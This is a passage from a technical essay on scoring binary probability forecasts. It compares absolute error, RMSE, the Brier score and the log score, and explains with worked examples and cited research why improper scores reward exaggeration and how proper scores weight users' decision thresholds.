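The expected MAE over many events is the average of these expected errors, so a longer record makes it more certain that the exaggerator will have the lower MAE.

In the example with four groups of 50 events, forecasting the observed proportions (0.02, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80) gives an outcome-level MAE of 0.295. Forecasting 0, 0, 0.5 and 1 gives a lower MAE of 0.23, even though it assigns probability 0 to 11 events that happened and probability 1 to 10 that did not. The RMSE of these forecasts is worse than that of the observed proportions, at 0.409 against 0.384, and their deviance is infinite. Smaller exaggerations can also lower MAE. B's forecast of 0.86 for the fourth group was too high by 0.06, but its MAE in that group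 is 0.284, compared with 0.320 for the correct forecast of 0.80.

Brier designed his score to keep forecasters from "playing the system", his complaint being that those who know how they are scored may forecast something other than what they expect. Under his score, he wrote, a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". He also wanted forecasters with no skill to give the climatological rate instead of always naming the most frequent class. Under absolute error, such forecasters do better by always naming the most frequent class. In Brier's example it rained on three of ten occasions, so a constant forecast of 0.3 has a mean squared error of 0.21 and an MAE of 0.42, while a constant forecast of 0 scores 0.30 on both.

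One argument for absolute error concerns forecasters who give the same probability every time. They show no skill, so it seems odd that they should get different scores. Meteorologists call the requirement that they get the same expected score equitability, and Jolliffe and Stephenson discuss it in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*. Absolute error meets this requirement when the base rate is 0.5, because every constant forecast then has an expected error of 0.5. Squared error does not, because always saying 0.5 scores 0.25 and always saying 0.9 scores 0.41. At any other base rate, absolute error fails the requirement too.

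Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that no score that averages a penalty over events can be both equitable and proper. An equitable score must give the same expected penalty to every constant forecast, whereas a proper score's expected penalty must be lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. They consider propriety more fundamental. That seems right, since it is easy to see without a score that a forecaster's numbers never change, but much harder to see that they are exaggerated.

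### Tangent lines and a repair

An honest forecaster, who reports f = p, has an expected absolute error of 2p(1 − p). Their expected Brier score is also 2p(1 − p) on Brier's original scale, which doubles the modern score. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) point out this coincidence in *Properization*. It means that one can't tell whether a score is proper from honest forecasters' expected scores alone, without also looking at those of forecasters who report something other than p.

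*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) gives the general condition for a score to be strictly proper. The paper uses rewards, so the sign is reversed here for penalties. If a score is strictly proper, the honest forecaster's expected penalty forms an arch when plotted against p. If the forecast stays fixed at f while p varies, the expected penalty is a weighted average of two fixed penalties, so it follows a straight line. The score is strictly proper if each such line touches the arch at p = f and lies above it everywhere else.

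On Brier's original scale, the line for a forecast f has slope 2(1 − 2f), the same as the arch's slope where the two meet. The line for absolute error meets the arch at the same point with half that slope, so it crosses the arch unless f is 0.5. Where the line is below the arch, the dishonest forecast has a lower expected error than the honest one.

The construction also works in reverse, so any smooth arch without straight stretches gives a proper score. The height of the arch's tangent at f is the penalty if the event happens when read at p = 1, and the penalty if it does not when read at p = 0. The arch p(1 − p) gives (1 − f)² and f², the modern Brier score, and the arch −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) gives the log score. There are infinitely many other such arches, so propriety alone is not enough to determine which score to use.

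Brehmer and Gneiting also describe a way to make improper scores proper. The scorer replaces each forecast with the report that would get the best expected score if the forecast were correct, then scores that report. For absolute error, this means rounding every forecast to 0 or 1. The repaired score is the misclassification rate, the share of events for which the forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. For the observed proportions in the example, it is 0.23, the same as the MAE of the exaggerated forecasts. Forecasters no longer gain by exaggerating, because the scorer already rounds every forecast. But the repaired score is not strictly proper, since forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 always get the same score.

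### The median of a proportion

Absolute error behaves this way because its expected value is smallest at the median. Raising a forecast slightly increases the error by that amount if the result is below the forecast and reduces it by the same amount if the result is above. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the expected error as long as the result is more likely to be above it than below it, which holds until the forecast reaches the median. Expected squared error is smallest at the mean. For a single event coded 0 or 1, the mean is p, but the median is 0 if p is below 0.5 and 1 if p is above 0.5. If p = 0.5, any value from 0 to 1 is a median.

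Absolute error can mislead with other quantities too. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows this with 100,000 simulated daily values of a volatile asset. The "statistician" knew the process and forecast the true mean each day, while the "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lower mean squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist had the lower MAE, 0.96 against 0.97. Most of the values were small and a few were very large, so the median was less than half the mean. A third forecaster, who reported the median, had an MAE of 0.86.

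Gneiting concludes that evaluators should either tell forecasters the scoring method in advance, or ask for a specific quantity and use a score that suits it. By that standard, absolute error is fine for someone who wants a median, but the median of a yes-or-no event shows only whether the event is more likely than not.

The median is more informative if the target is the observed proportion of a group. When n independent events each have probability p, the median number of occurrences lies between the two whole numbers on either side of np. The median proportion is therefore within 1/n of p. If np is itself a whole number, the median proportion is exactly p and honesty is best. For p = 0.7, the forecast with the smallest expected absolute error is:

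| Events in the group | Best forecast |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 0.7 |

In very small groups, the forecast that minimizes expected absolute error moves in large jumps as p changes, and with two events it can even be too close to 0.5. With 50 events it is always less than 0.02 from p. By contrast, expected squared error at the proportion level is (f − p)² + p(1 − p)/n, which is smallest at f = p for any group size.

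An error of just under 0.02 is negligible for an event with a probability of 0.7, but not for a rare one. Suppose each of 50 independent events has a true probability of 0.01. The probability that none of them happens is 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605, so the median proportion that happen is 0. The expected absolute error is 0.0100 for a forecast of 0 and 0.0121 for a forecast of the true probability. With groups of 50, a forecast of 0 minimizes the expected absolute error whenever the true probability is below about 1.4%. But a forecaster who gave these 50 events a probability of 0 would have a 39.5% chance of an infinite deviance, because at least one of them might happen.

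Larger groups help only gradually. For p = 0.01, the median, and so the best forecast, stays at 0 until the group has 69 events, when it jumps to 1/69, or 0.0145. At 100 events it is exactly 0.01, and at 150 it drops to 0.0067, a third too low. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the group needs 693 events before the best forecast rises above 0. Businesses meet the same problem with products that sell only occasionally. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) warns that means and medians differ for such intermittent series, and cites Kolassa's argument that fitting a model by squared error makes no sense if it will be judged by absolute error.

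All these figures are for independent events. If the 50 events either all happen or all fail to happen, the observed proportion can only be 0 or 1, and the best report is again 0 or 1, however large the group is.

### Scatter and the misreading of Brier scores

The formula for expected squared error has a counterpart for actual records. In a group where the observed proportion is y and every event has the forecast f, the mean squared error is exactly

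(f − y)² + y(1 − y)

Here (f − y)² is the squared distance between the forecast and the proportion, and y(1 − y) is the variance of single outcomes around that proportion. In the example, the variance averages 0.1474 over the four groups. B's error of 0.06 in the last group adds 0.0036 to that group's score and 0.0009 to the average, which brings B's total to 0.1483.

Absolute error does not split this way, because in a single group it equals y + f(1 − 2y), which has no term that is smallest when f = y.

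Several common mistakes come from overlooking the scatter. Hoessly (2025), in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*, lists five that he attributes to clinical research, and his points also apply to RMSE. The most basic is thinking that a perfect model has a Brier score of 0. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a forecaster who knows every one of them still scores about 0.167. A model scores 0 only if every forecast is either 0 or 1 and turns out right. In medicine, a score of 0 is more likely to come from a mistake in the analysis than from a perfect model.

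The formula also shows how much the expected score depends on the difficulty of the events. An error of 0.1 in a forecast adds 0.01 to the expected score, whatever the true probability. But even a perfect forecaster's expected score rises by 0.07 when the events' true probability goes from 0.1 to 0.2. This makes it risky to compare Brier scores from different sets of events.

Hoessly simulated outcomes from two models he had fitted to American health survey data. Perfect forecasts of who smokes had a median score of 0.168. Forecasts of osteoporosis that were 0.1 too high for everyone had a median of 0.064, because only 7% of people in the data had osteoporosis. Imperfect forecasts can score better than perfect ones even when the base rates match. In two simulations where about half the events happened, forecasts with random errors of up to 0.2 scored 0.179 on evenly spread probabilities,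 while perfect forecasts scored 0.200 on probabilities that bunched around one half.

People also misread the comparison with the null model, whose Brier score is the base rate times one minus the base rate. For osteoporosis, perfect forecasts beat the null model by only about 0.011. A clinician might dismiss such a model as useless, though no forecaster could have done better with the same information. With 300 events and true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 0.2, perfect forecasts even scored worse than the null model in 6% of Hoessly's simulated records. The null model has an advantage because its single forecast is calculated from the outcomes.

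A low Brier score does not guarantee calibration either. In another simulation, one set of forecasts was 0.1 too high throughout, except where capped at 1, and another was 0.1 too high or too low at random. Both had a median Brier score of 0.176. In the first set, the average forecast was 0.095 above the share of events that happened, while in the second the two matched. That difference would matter a great deal to a hospital that plans beds from the sum of its forecasts, but the Brier score does not show it.

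Squared error also ignores whether a forecast is above or below the true probability. Hoessly gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.10. A forecast of 0 has an expected score of 0.1000, which is better than the 0.1125 for a forecast of 0.25, even though a forecast of 0 means the event cannot happen. Many people would prefer the forecast of 0.25, and the log score also ranks it higher.

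### How MAE, RMSE and the Brier score are related

Let eᵢ be the size of the error for event i. The variance of these sizes is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean:

(1/N) Σ (eᵢ − MAE)² = RMSE² − MAE²

The left side cannot be negative, so MAE never exceeds RMSE. The two are equal only if all errors are the same size. Since every error lies between 0 and 1, squaring cannot make it larger, so the Brier score never exceeds MAE. For the observed proportions in the example, the Brier score is 0.147, MAE is 0.295 and RMSE is 0.384.

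Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, suggest reading an RMSE of 0.29 as the score a forecaster would get by giving 29% to every event that did not happen and 71% to every event that did. It is wrong to call RMSE the average distance between forecasts and outcomes.

In the example, MAE is exactly twice the Brier score. This is true of any calibrated forecaster. For a single event with outcome y, one can check for y = 0 and y = 1 that

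|f − y| − 2(f − y)² = (f − y)(1 − 2f)

If we average this equation over all events with the same forecast f, the right side becomes the difference between f and the observed proportion, multiplied by 1 − 2f. For calibrated forecasts that difference is zero, so MAE = 2 × Brier score. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) give a longer proof of the same relation in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*. If forecasts equal the true probabilities, the relation holds for the expected values, but a real record will deviate from it a little by chance.

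So MAE would rank calibrated forecasters in the same order as the Brier score, but a forecaster can lower MAE by giving up calibration. If forecasts are too extreme, (f − y)(1 − 2f) is negative on average, and MAE falls below twice the Brier score. For example, the forecasts 0, 0, 0.5 and 1 have an MAE of 0.23, and twice their Brier score is 0.335. However, an MAE equal to twice the Brier score doesn't prove that forecasts are calibrated. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has an MAE of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.25, whether or not half the events happen.

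### The square root and the incentive to exaggerate

If one forecaster has a lower Brier score than another on the same events, that forecaster also has a lower RMSE, because taking the square root preserves the order. Kučinskas and colleagues built an index for the benchmark ForecastBench by subtracting the square root of the Brier score from 1. They originally wrote that the index was strictly proper because it is a monotonic function of the Brier score. Two readers, Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti, pointed out the error, and the claim was removed on 5 March 2026.

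With a single question the error is plain, because the root of (f − y)² is |f − y|. RMSE is then the same as MAE, and the best report is 0 or 1. With two independent questions, each with a true probability of 70%, the possible results are:

| Result | Probability | RMSE for 70% on both | RMSE for 100% on both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both happen | 0.49 | 0.300 | 0 |
| One happens | 0.42 | 0.539 | 0.707 |
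| Neither happens | 0.09 | 0.700 | 1 |
| Expected | | 0.436 | 0.387 |

Honest forecasts have a better expected Brier score than exaggerated ones, 0.21 against 0.30, but a worse expected RMSE. If both events happen, exaggerating lowers the Brier score by 0.09 and RMSE by 0.30. If only one happens, it raises the Brier score by 0.21 but RMSE by only 0.17. The square root is steepest near zero, so RMSE rewards a perfect record enough to make exaggerating worth the risk.

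The same thing happens when risk-seeking forecasters are paid by a proper score. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* describes 1970 work by Winkler and Murphy on the quadratic score, in which risk-seeking forecasters reported very sharp probabilities and risk-averse ones reported probabilities close to uniform. Scoring by RMSE gives a risk-neutral forecaster the incentives of a risk-seeking one.

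The gamble becomes less attractive as questions accumulate. For independent questions with a true probability of 70%, the report with the lowest expected RMSE is:

| Questions | Best report |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 87% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 72.4% |
| 100 | 70.2% |

To see why, find where the slope of expected RMSE with respect to f is zero. Write ȳ for the share of the questions that resolve yes and E for the expected value. The condition is

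f = E[ȳ / RMSE] / E[1 / RMSE]

The best report is thus an average of ȳ over all possible records, with extra weight on those with a low RMSE. When p is 0.7, those are the records with more events than usual, so the average is above 0.7. With many questions, RMSE hardly varies between possible records, so the weights become nearly equal and the average approaches p. For large N, the best report is roughly p + (p − 0.5)/N. Kučinskas and colleagues give a similar argument from the law of large numbers, and they also calculate that the best report for ten questions is very close to the true probability.

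At ten questions, moving from 70% to 72.4% lowers the expected RMSE only from 0.4538 to 0.4532. That is too small a gain to tempt most forecasters, so RMSE is suitable for a benchmark with hundreds of independent questions. But if a hundred questions all depend on the same election, they may offer almost as much reason to exaggerate as a single one. The incentive also depends on when the scorer takes the root. If a contest calculates an RMSE over three questions each week and then averages the weeks, the best forecast for a true 70% is 87%, however many weeks the contest runs. If the scorer takes the root for each question separately, the average is the MAE.

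Other useful transformations have the same weakness. The Brier skill score divides a forecaster's Brier score by that of a reference forecast and subtracts the result from 1. Jolliffe and Stephenson note that if the reference is the base rate of the same events, this score is proper only in the limit of a large record. The outcomes then affect the denominator as well as the numerator, as they also do in deviance explained. Any of these measures can safely rank forecasters on one record, but rewarding forecasters according to its value is not quite the same as rewarding them according to the underlying proper score.

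### Thresholds and the cost of mistakes

Another way to understand squared and absolute error is to start from the people who use the forecasts. Suppose a town grits its roads whenever the forecast chance of ice is above some threshold. If gritting on a night without ice costs 1 and failing to grit on an icy night costs 4, gritting has the lower expected cost when the chance of ice is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call this number the cost proportion, c. They scale the costs so that a false alarm costs 2c and a miss costs 2(1 − c), and calculate users' average loss as c varies from 0 to 1.

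Consider users who know their costs and set the threshold equal to c, with every value of c equally likely. If ice forms after a forecast of f, the users with c above f have failed to grit. Their loss, averaged over all users, is

∫ from f to 1 of 2(1 − c) dc = (1 − f)²

If no ice forms, the users with c below f have gritted for nothing, and the average loss is

∫ from 0 to f of 2c dc = f²

For users who choose their thresholds sensibly, the expected loss on each forecast is its squared error, so the Brier score is their expected loss over all the forecasts. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues trace the idea to a 1966 paper by the meteorologist Allan Murphy.

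Now suppose that users pick a threshold at random between 0 and 1, without regard to their costs. If ice forms, the threshold is above f with probability 1 − f, and a miss costs 1 on average, so the expected loss is 1 − f. If no ice forms, the expected loss is f. These are the absolute errors, so MAE is the expected loss of users who choose their thresholds this way.

Seen this way, rewarding exaggeration makes some sense. When the chance of ice is 70%, a random threshold will be above the honest forecast 30% of the time, and the town will then leave the roads alone even if its costs favour gritting. If the forecast is 100%, the town will grit whatever the threshold. The forecaster is in effect making the decision for users who can't be trusted to make it, but this does a disservice to users who know their own costs.

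Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accept that random thresholds are unrealistic, because people nearly always know something about their costs. They suggest MAE as a worst-case measure for when information about costs is missing, unreliable or even malicious. The difference between MAE and the Brier score is then the amount by which knowing their costs reduces users' expected loss, and for calibrated forecasts the reduction is half.

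The assumption that every c is equally likely is also a strong one. How well a forecaster would serve towns with c = 0.9 is irrelevant to a town with c = 0.2. Gneiting and Raftery explain that other proper scores correspond to other weights on c. The log score weights each c by 1/[c(1 − c)], so a cost proportion of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5. Someone who knows which decisions the forecasts will inform can evaluate them better by calculating the losses for those decisions than by using any standard score.

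Some users also don't take probabilities at face value. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare two models on the same data, a decision tree and a simple statistical classifier known as naive Bayes. For users who set the threshold equal to c, the tree is better, with an expected loss of 0.231 against 0.328. Other users might rely only on the order of the probabilities and set the threshold so that the share of cases left unflagged matches c, which means they flag fewer cases when false alarms cost more. For them, naive Bayes is better, with an expected loss of 0.188 against 0.248, because it ordered the cases better even though its probabilities were poor. A user who can recalibrate a model before using it may therefore reasonably prefer the one with the worse Brier score.

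## Why the measures can rank forecasters differently

Among the three forecasters of the 200 events, A comes first by MAE and RMSE but last by deviance. The scores below compare each group's forecast with its observed proportion, and lower is better in every column:

| | MAE | RMSE | Deviance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.0045 | 0.009 | 2.82 |
| B | 0.0150 | 0.030 | 1.35 |
| C | 0.0225 | 0.026 | 0.75 |
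| Order, best first | A, B, C | A, C, B | C, B, A |

The orders by MAE and by deviance are exact opposites, although all three columns come from the same forecasts and the same 76 occurrences.

The measures can rank two forecasters differently only when errors from several events are added up. On a single yes-or-no event, every sensible measure gives the better score to the forecaster who assigned the higher probability to what happened. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, shows that the Brier and log scores can disagree about a single event only if it has more than two possible outcomes. Over many yes-or-no events, one forecaster usually does better on some and worse on others, and the measures give those errors different relative weights.

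### One large miss or three small ones

B missed one group by 0.06, and C missed three groups by 0.03 each. The misses add up to 0.06 for B and 0.09 for C, so B has the lower MAE. The squares of the misses add up to 0.0036 for B and 0.0027 for C, so C has the lower RMSE. The rankings differ because one miss of 0.06 counts as much as two misses of 0.03 under MAE but as much as four under RMSE, and C made three.

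Deviance also ranks C ahead of B. In the fourth group, where both forecasts were too high, B's miss was twice as large as C's and added more than four times as much deviance, 1.35 against 0.31.

Scoring by single outcomes leaves the order by RMSE unchanged, because it adds the same 0.1474 to every forecaster's mean squared error. But it changes the order by MAE to B, A, C, with scores of 0.286, 0.290 and 0.295. B moves ahead of A because exaggerating in the fourth group lowers B's outcome-level MAE. C scores the same as the observed proportions would, because C gained as much by exaggerating in the fourth group as it lost by hedging in the second.

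### A small miss near zero

A's only miss was 0.018, smaller than any of the others', but it was in the group where events were rarest. To see why deviance penalizes it so heavily, take a group of n events with forecast f and observed proportion y. Its deviance is

2n { y ln(y/f) + (1 − y) ln[(1 − y)/(1 − f)] }

Treat this as a function of y. At y = f, both its value and its slope are zero, and its second derivative is 2n/[f(1 − f)]. For small errors, therefore,

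Deviance of a group ≈ n (y − f)² / [f(1 − f)]

The deviance is roughly a squared error divided by f(1 − f)/n, which is the variance of the observed proportion if f is the true probability. In a group of 50 events, the observed proportion typically differs from a true probability of 0.50 by about 0.07, but from a true probability of 0.02 by only about 0.02. A miss of 0.018 is about a quarter of the typical difference in the first case and nearly all of it in the second. Since f(1 − f) is 0.25 at 0.50 and 0.0196 at 0.02, the same miss adds about 13 times as much to the deviance at 0.02.

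The approximation is close for C, giving 0.25, 0.18 and 0.32 for the three groups with errors, against exact values of 0.26, 0.18 and 0.31. For B it gives 1.50 instead of 1.35. For A it gives 8.12, nearly three times the exact 2.82, because the approximation assumes small errors and this error is nine times as large as the forecast. It still explains the direction of the reversal, but it shouldn't replace the exact formula when forecasts are close to 0 or 1.

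### Errors and the users they mislead

The example of the town that grits its roads leads to a single form for all proper scores. Suppose a user acts whenever the forecast exceeds a threshold t. Acting when the event does not happen costs t, and failing to act when it does happen costs 1 − t. In a group with observed proportion y, always acting costs t(1 − y) per event and never acting costs (1 − t)y. The first cost minus the second is t − y, so acting is the better policy if y is above t, and the wrong policy costs an extra |t − y| per event.

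A forecast f leads this user to the wrong policy only if t lies between f and y. If w(t) is the weight given to users with threshold t, their total extra loss per event is

∫ from y to f of (t − y) w(t) dt

With a weight of 1 for every threshold, this is half the squared error, ½(f − y)², and the half doesn't affect rankings. With a weight of 1/[t(1 − t)], it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from f to y, and multiplying that by 2n gives the group's deviance.

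A's miss would mislead users with thresholds between 0.002 and 0.02, and B's would mislead those with thresholds between 0.80 and 0.86. The Brier score weights all these users equally, so it penalizes B's miss more, because that miss affects more of them and harms them more. The log score gives a weight of 501 at a threshold of 0.002, 51 at 0.02 and only 7 at 0.83, which is enough to make it penalize A's miss more. It spreads its weight evenly over the log odds, so thresholds from 0.001 to 0.01 get slightly more weight in total than those from 0.1 to 0.5. The Brier score gives the second range 44 times as much weight as the first.

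Schervish proved in 1989 that essentially every proper score is a weighting of thresholds in this sense. For smooth scores, Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, give a short argument. Let L₁(f) be the penalty if the event happens and L₀(f) the penalty if it does not. Honesty can have the best expected score only if p L₁(f) + (1 − p) L₀(f) has zero slope at f = p, which means that

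−L₁′(p) / (1 − p) = L₀′(p) / p

The common value of the two sides is the weight w(p). The score is proper if the weight is never negative, and strictly proper if it is positive almost everywhere. For the log score, both sides equal 1/[p(1 − p)], and for squared error both equal 2. For absolute error, the left side is 1/(1 − p) and the right side is 1/p. These are equal only at p = 0.5, so no weighting of users who act on their own thresholds can produce MAE. The same test rules out every power of the error except the square.

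Buja and colleagues show that if the true probability is p, forecasting a nearby value f instead adds about ½ w(p)(f − p)² to the expected penalty, where w(p) is the score's weight at p. Two strictly proper scores with different weights can therefore rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even though both give honest forecasts the best expected score. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a more accessible proof of Schervish's theorem under restrictive assumptions and extends the same form to estimates of quantities other than yes-or-no outcomes.

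### Choosing the weights

Economists read w(t) as a description of the public, with w(t) being the weight given to people who act when the probability of the event exceeds t. *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification* (Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger, 2015) uses the example of a storm warning for a coastal town. A fisherman who could lose a boat stays ashore if the chance of a storm is above 25%, while a restaurant owner sends staff home only if it is above 75%. Mistaking a probability of 0.30 for 0.20 can change the fisherman's plans but not the restaurant owner's. The Brier and log scores give these two people equal weight because both scores use a w(t) that is symmetric around 0.5. Elliott and colleagues see no general reason for that symmetry and suggest alternatives such as w(t) = 1/t, which gives more weight to people with low thresholds.

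Buja and colleagues collect many of the possible weights in one formula, the beta family:

w(t) = t^(α−1) (1 − t)^(β−1)

When α and β are both 0, the formula gives the log score, and when both are 1, it gives the Brier score. As both increase together, the weight concentrates around 0.5 and the score approaches the misclassification rate. Setting α/(α + β) equal to c favours the threshold c, and larger values of α and β concentrate the weight more narrowly around it. For the gritting town, with its threshold of 20%, α = 2 and β = 8 would work.

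All the scores in this family with the values below are strictly proper, yet applied to A, B and C they produce every possible order:

| α | β | Description | Order, best first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | Log score | C, B, A |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Between log and Brier | C, A, B |
| 1 | 1 | Brier score | A, C, B |
| 2 | 2 | More weight near 0.5 | A, B, C |
| 0 | 1 | w(t) = 1/t | B, C, A |
| 2 | 8 | Most weight around 0.2 | B, A, C |

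The last row makes sense for the town. B was exactly right about the group with a proportion of 0.20, and a likely event leads to the same decision at a threshold of 20% whether its chance is 80% or 86%. C forecast 0.23 for that group, which could lead a town with a threshold of 22% to grit when it should not. A's tenfold error in the first group hardly matters, because 0.002 and 0.02 are both far below the threshold.

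Someone who chooses the score after seeing the results can therefore rank any of the three forecasters first, even using only proper scores. The choice needs a justification from outside the data, ideally based on the decisions the forecasts will inform, and it is more convincing if the scorer makes it before seeing the results.

The choice of weighting doesn't affect which of two forecasters scores better if one has a lower average loss at every threshold from 0 to 1. Dimitriadis and colleagues plot these losses in a graph known as a Murphy diagram. In their example of solar flare forecasts, the curve for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration is below the Korean Space Weather Agency's everywhere. None of A, B and C beats another at every threshold, because each makes an error that the others avoid.

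### Errors towards and away from one half

If two forecasts miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions, the Brier score treats them alike. The log score prefers the one closer to 0.5, as Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proves. (If the true probability is exactly 0.5, the log score treats them alike too.) For an event with a true probability of 0.8, the expected scores are:

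| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 0.1700 | 0.526 |
| 0.80 | 0.1600 | 0.500 |
| 0.89 | 0.1681 | 0.535 |
| 0.90 | 0.1700 | 0.545 |

If the true probability is 0.80, forecasts of 0.70 and 0.90 tie on the Brier score, but 0.70 has the better log score. A forecast of 0.89 is closer to 0.80 than 0.70 is, so it has the better Brier score, but its log score is still worse. Machete proves that the two scores always disagree in this way when the overconfident error is slightly smaller than the underconfident one. In this example, an overconfident forecast has a better log score than 0.70 only if it is below about 0.88.

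The threshold weights explain both results. The log score's weight rises towards 0 and 1, so an error in either direction crosses thresholds with more weight. The Brier score's weight is the same at every threshold. A third proper score, the spherical score, divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √[f² + (1 − f)²]. Its weight is highest at 0.5, and Machete finds that it gives the better score to the more confident of two forecasts with equal errors.

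A's forecast for the first group shows how much the direction of an error can affect the deviance. The observed proportion was 0.02 and A said 0.002. If A had said 0.038, the error would have been the same size, so MAE and RMSE would not have changed. The deviance would have been 0.53 instead of 2.82, and A would have come first on all three measures.

When the log score favors the forecast closer to 0.5, that forecast isn't always the safer one. If the true probability is 0.55, a forecast of 0.35 gets a better log score on average than one of 0.75, even though 0.35 is on the wrong side of one half. Someone who only needs to know which result is more likely would be better off with 0.75.

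### Rare events

For rare events, the Brier score can rank a forecast that rules the event out above one that doesn't. If the true probability is p, a forecast of f adds (f − p)² to the expected score and a forecast of 0 adds p², so 0 scores better than any f above 2p. *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a true probability of 0.001. That is comparable to the estimated chance, just before the L'Aquila earthquake in Italy, of an earthquake above magnitude 5.5 near where it struck. At that probability, a forecast of 0 has a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 0.0021.

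Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.001. A forecast of 0 would have an infinite expected penalty under the log score, but the Brier and log scores can rank forecasts differently even when none of them is 0. A forecast of 0.0001 is ten times too low, and a forecast of 0.0021 is about twice too high. The lower forecast does better on the Brier score, adding 0.81 millionths to the expected penalty compared with 1.21 millionths for the higher one. The higher forecast does better on the log score, adding 0.00036 compared with 0.00140.

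Neither ranking is absurd, because the two forecasts mislead different users. A forecast of 0 misleads users with thresholds below 0.001, who should take precautions but won't. A forecast of 0.0021 misleads users with thresholds between 0.001 and 0.0021, who will take precautions that are not worth taking. The second range is slightly wider, so the Brier score, which counts all thresholds equally, favors the forecast of 0. A city that acts only when the probability is above 1% will do nothing under either forecast.

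Serafini and colleagues recommend matching the score to the task. They suggest the log score may suit an alarm system, where overconfidence could lead to deaths, and the Brier score may suit uses where overconfidence is less dangerous. This advice is reasonable if nobody knows the alarm threshold.

The Brier and log scores can rank forecasters the same way even when events are rare. Suppose one forecaster gives a probability of 1/1,000 to each of 10,000 map cells and another gives 1/3,000. The Brier score favours the first if more than 6.67 cells have an earthquake, and the log score does so if more than 6.07 do. Because the count is a whole number, the two scores always favour the same forecaster. Serafini and colleagues also calculate confidence intervals for the difference in scores and find that both scores can separate these forecasters only if more than 12 cells or fewer than 2 have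 an earthquake. For counts from 2 to 12, the choice of score matters less than the length of the record, which is too short to rank the forecasters with confidence under either score.

### The dispute over small probabilities

Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, calls for meteorologists to stop using that score. In the paper's example, which Hoessly repeats, an event has a true probability of 1/10, and a forecast of 0 gets a better Brier score on average than a forecast of 1/4. Jewson calls the forecast of 0 "a disaster" because the event it rules out happens one time in ten, while the forecast of 1/4 is only inexact. The same happens with a true probability of 1/1,000 and forecasts of 0 and 1/400. Jewson argues that people compare small probabilities by their ratio, while the Brier score uses their difference. Jewson proposes using the likelihood instead, which ranks forecasters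 in the same order as the log score.

The two scores can also disagree when neither forecast is zero. With a true probability of 1/10, the log score ranks a forecast of 0.25 above one of 0.02, while the Brier score ranks 0.02 higher. But Jewson overstates the case for likelihood by saying that it ranks the forecast of 1/4 above the forecast of 0 in every sample. If the event never happens, the forecast of 0 has a likelihood of 1, the highest possible. With ten independent events that each have a true probability of 1/10, there is a 35% chance that none of them happens.

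Selten (1998) makes the opposite objection in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*. In a passage that Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, he says that the log score gives great weight to small differences between small probabilities and treats a wrong forecast of zero as "an unforgivable sin", a value judgment he finds unacceptable. Capping the forecasts weakens the second complaint but not the first. If an event has a true probability of 0.001, forecasting 0.0001 adds as much to the expected log score as forecasting 0.527 for an event with a true probability of 0.5. An insurer might think that about right, but someone who follows elections would probably find the second error far more important.

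Selten also gives a formal argument, which Bickel summarizes. Suppose two forecasters disagree and one of them is exactly right. Selten requires that the expected loss of the one who is wrong be the same whichever of them it is. He proves that the Brier score is the only proper score that meets this condition, apart from rescaled versions, and Savage had proved a similar result for yes-or-no events in 1971. In terms of thresholds, if the two forecasts are p and f, the condition is

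∫ from p to f of (t − p) w(t) dt = ∫ from p to f of (f − t) w(t) dt

The two sides can be equal for every pair of forecasts only if the weight is constant. If the weight rose anywhere, an interval there would have more weight in its upper half, and the left side would be larger. The weight for deviance is not constant, so swapping the forecast and the observed proportion changes the deviance.

Whether a score should be symmetric depends on what it is meant to measure. If the true probability is 0.02 and a forecaster says 0.002, events happen ten times as often as the forecaster expects. If the true probability is 0.002 and the forecaster says 0.02, most groups of 50 have no events, which would not be very surprising even if the forecast were right. The first error therefore takes less data to detect. A score meant to measure evidence should be asymmetric for this reason, but a score meant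 to measure the distance between two probabilities need not be.

Bickel defends the log score on the first of these grounds. It is the only common score whose differences translate directly into likelihood ratios, which an evaluator can use to update beliefs about which forecaster is right. An evaluator who began by giving A and C even odds of having the true probabilities should now favour C by 2.8 to 1. Differences in Brier score don't give this ratio. The argument is strongest if one of the forecasters has the true probabilities. When all of them are wrong, as is usually the case, the likelihood ratio still shows whose forecasts made the data more probable, but not whose errors would do more harm.

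Another argument for the log score is that it depends only on the probability given to what happened, not on how the forecaster divided the rest among the other possibilities. An older proof showed that it is the only proper score with this property, assuming the score is differentiable, and McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* removes that assumption. The property may be a good reason to choose the log score when there are three or more possible outcomes. It doesn't narrow the choice for yes-or-no events, because the probability of one outcome determines that of the other, so every score has the property.

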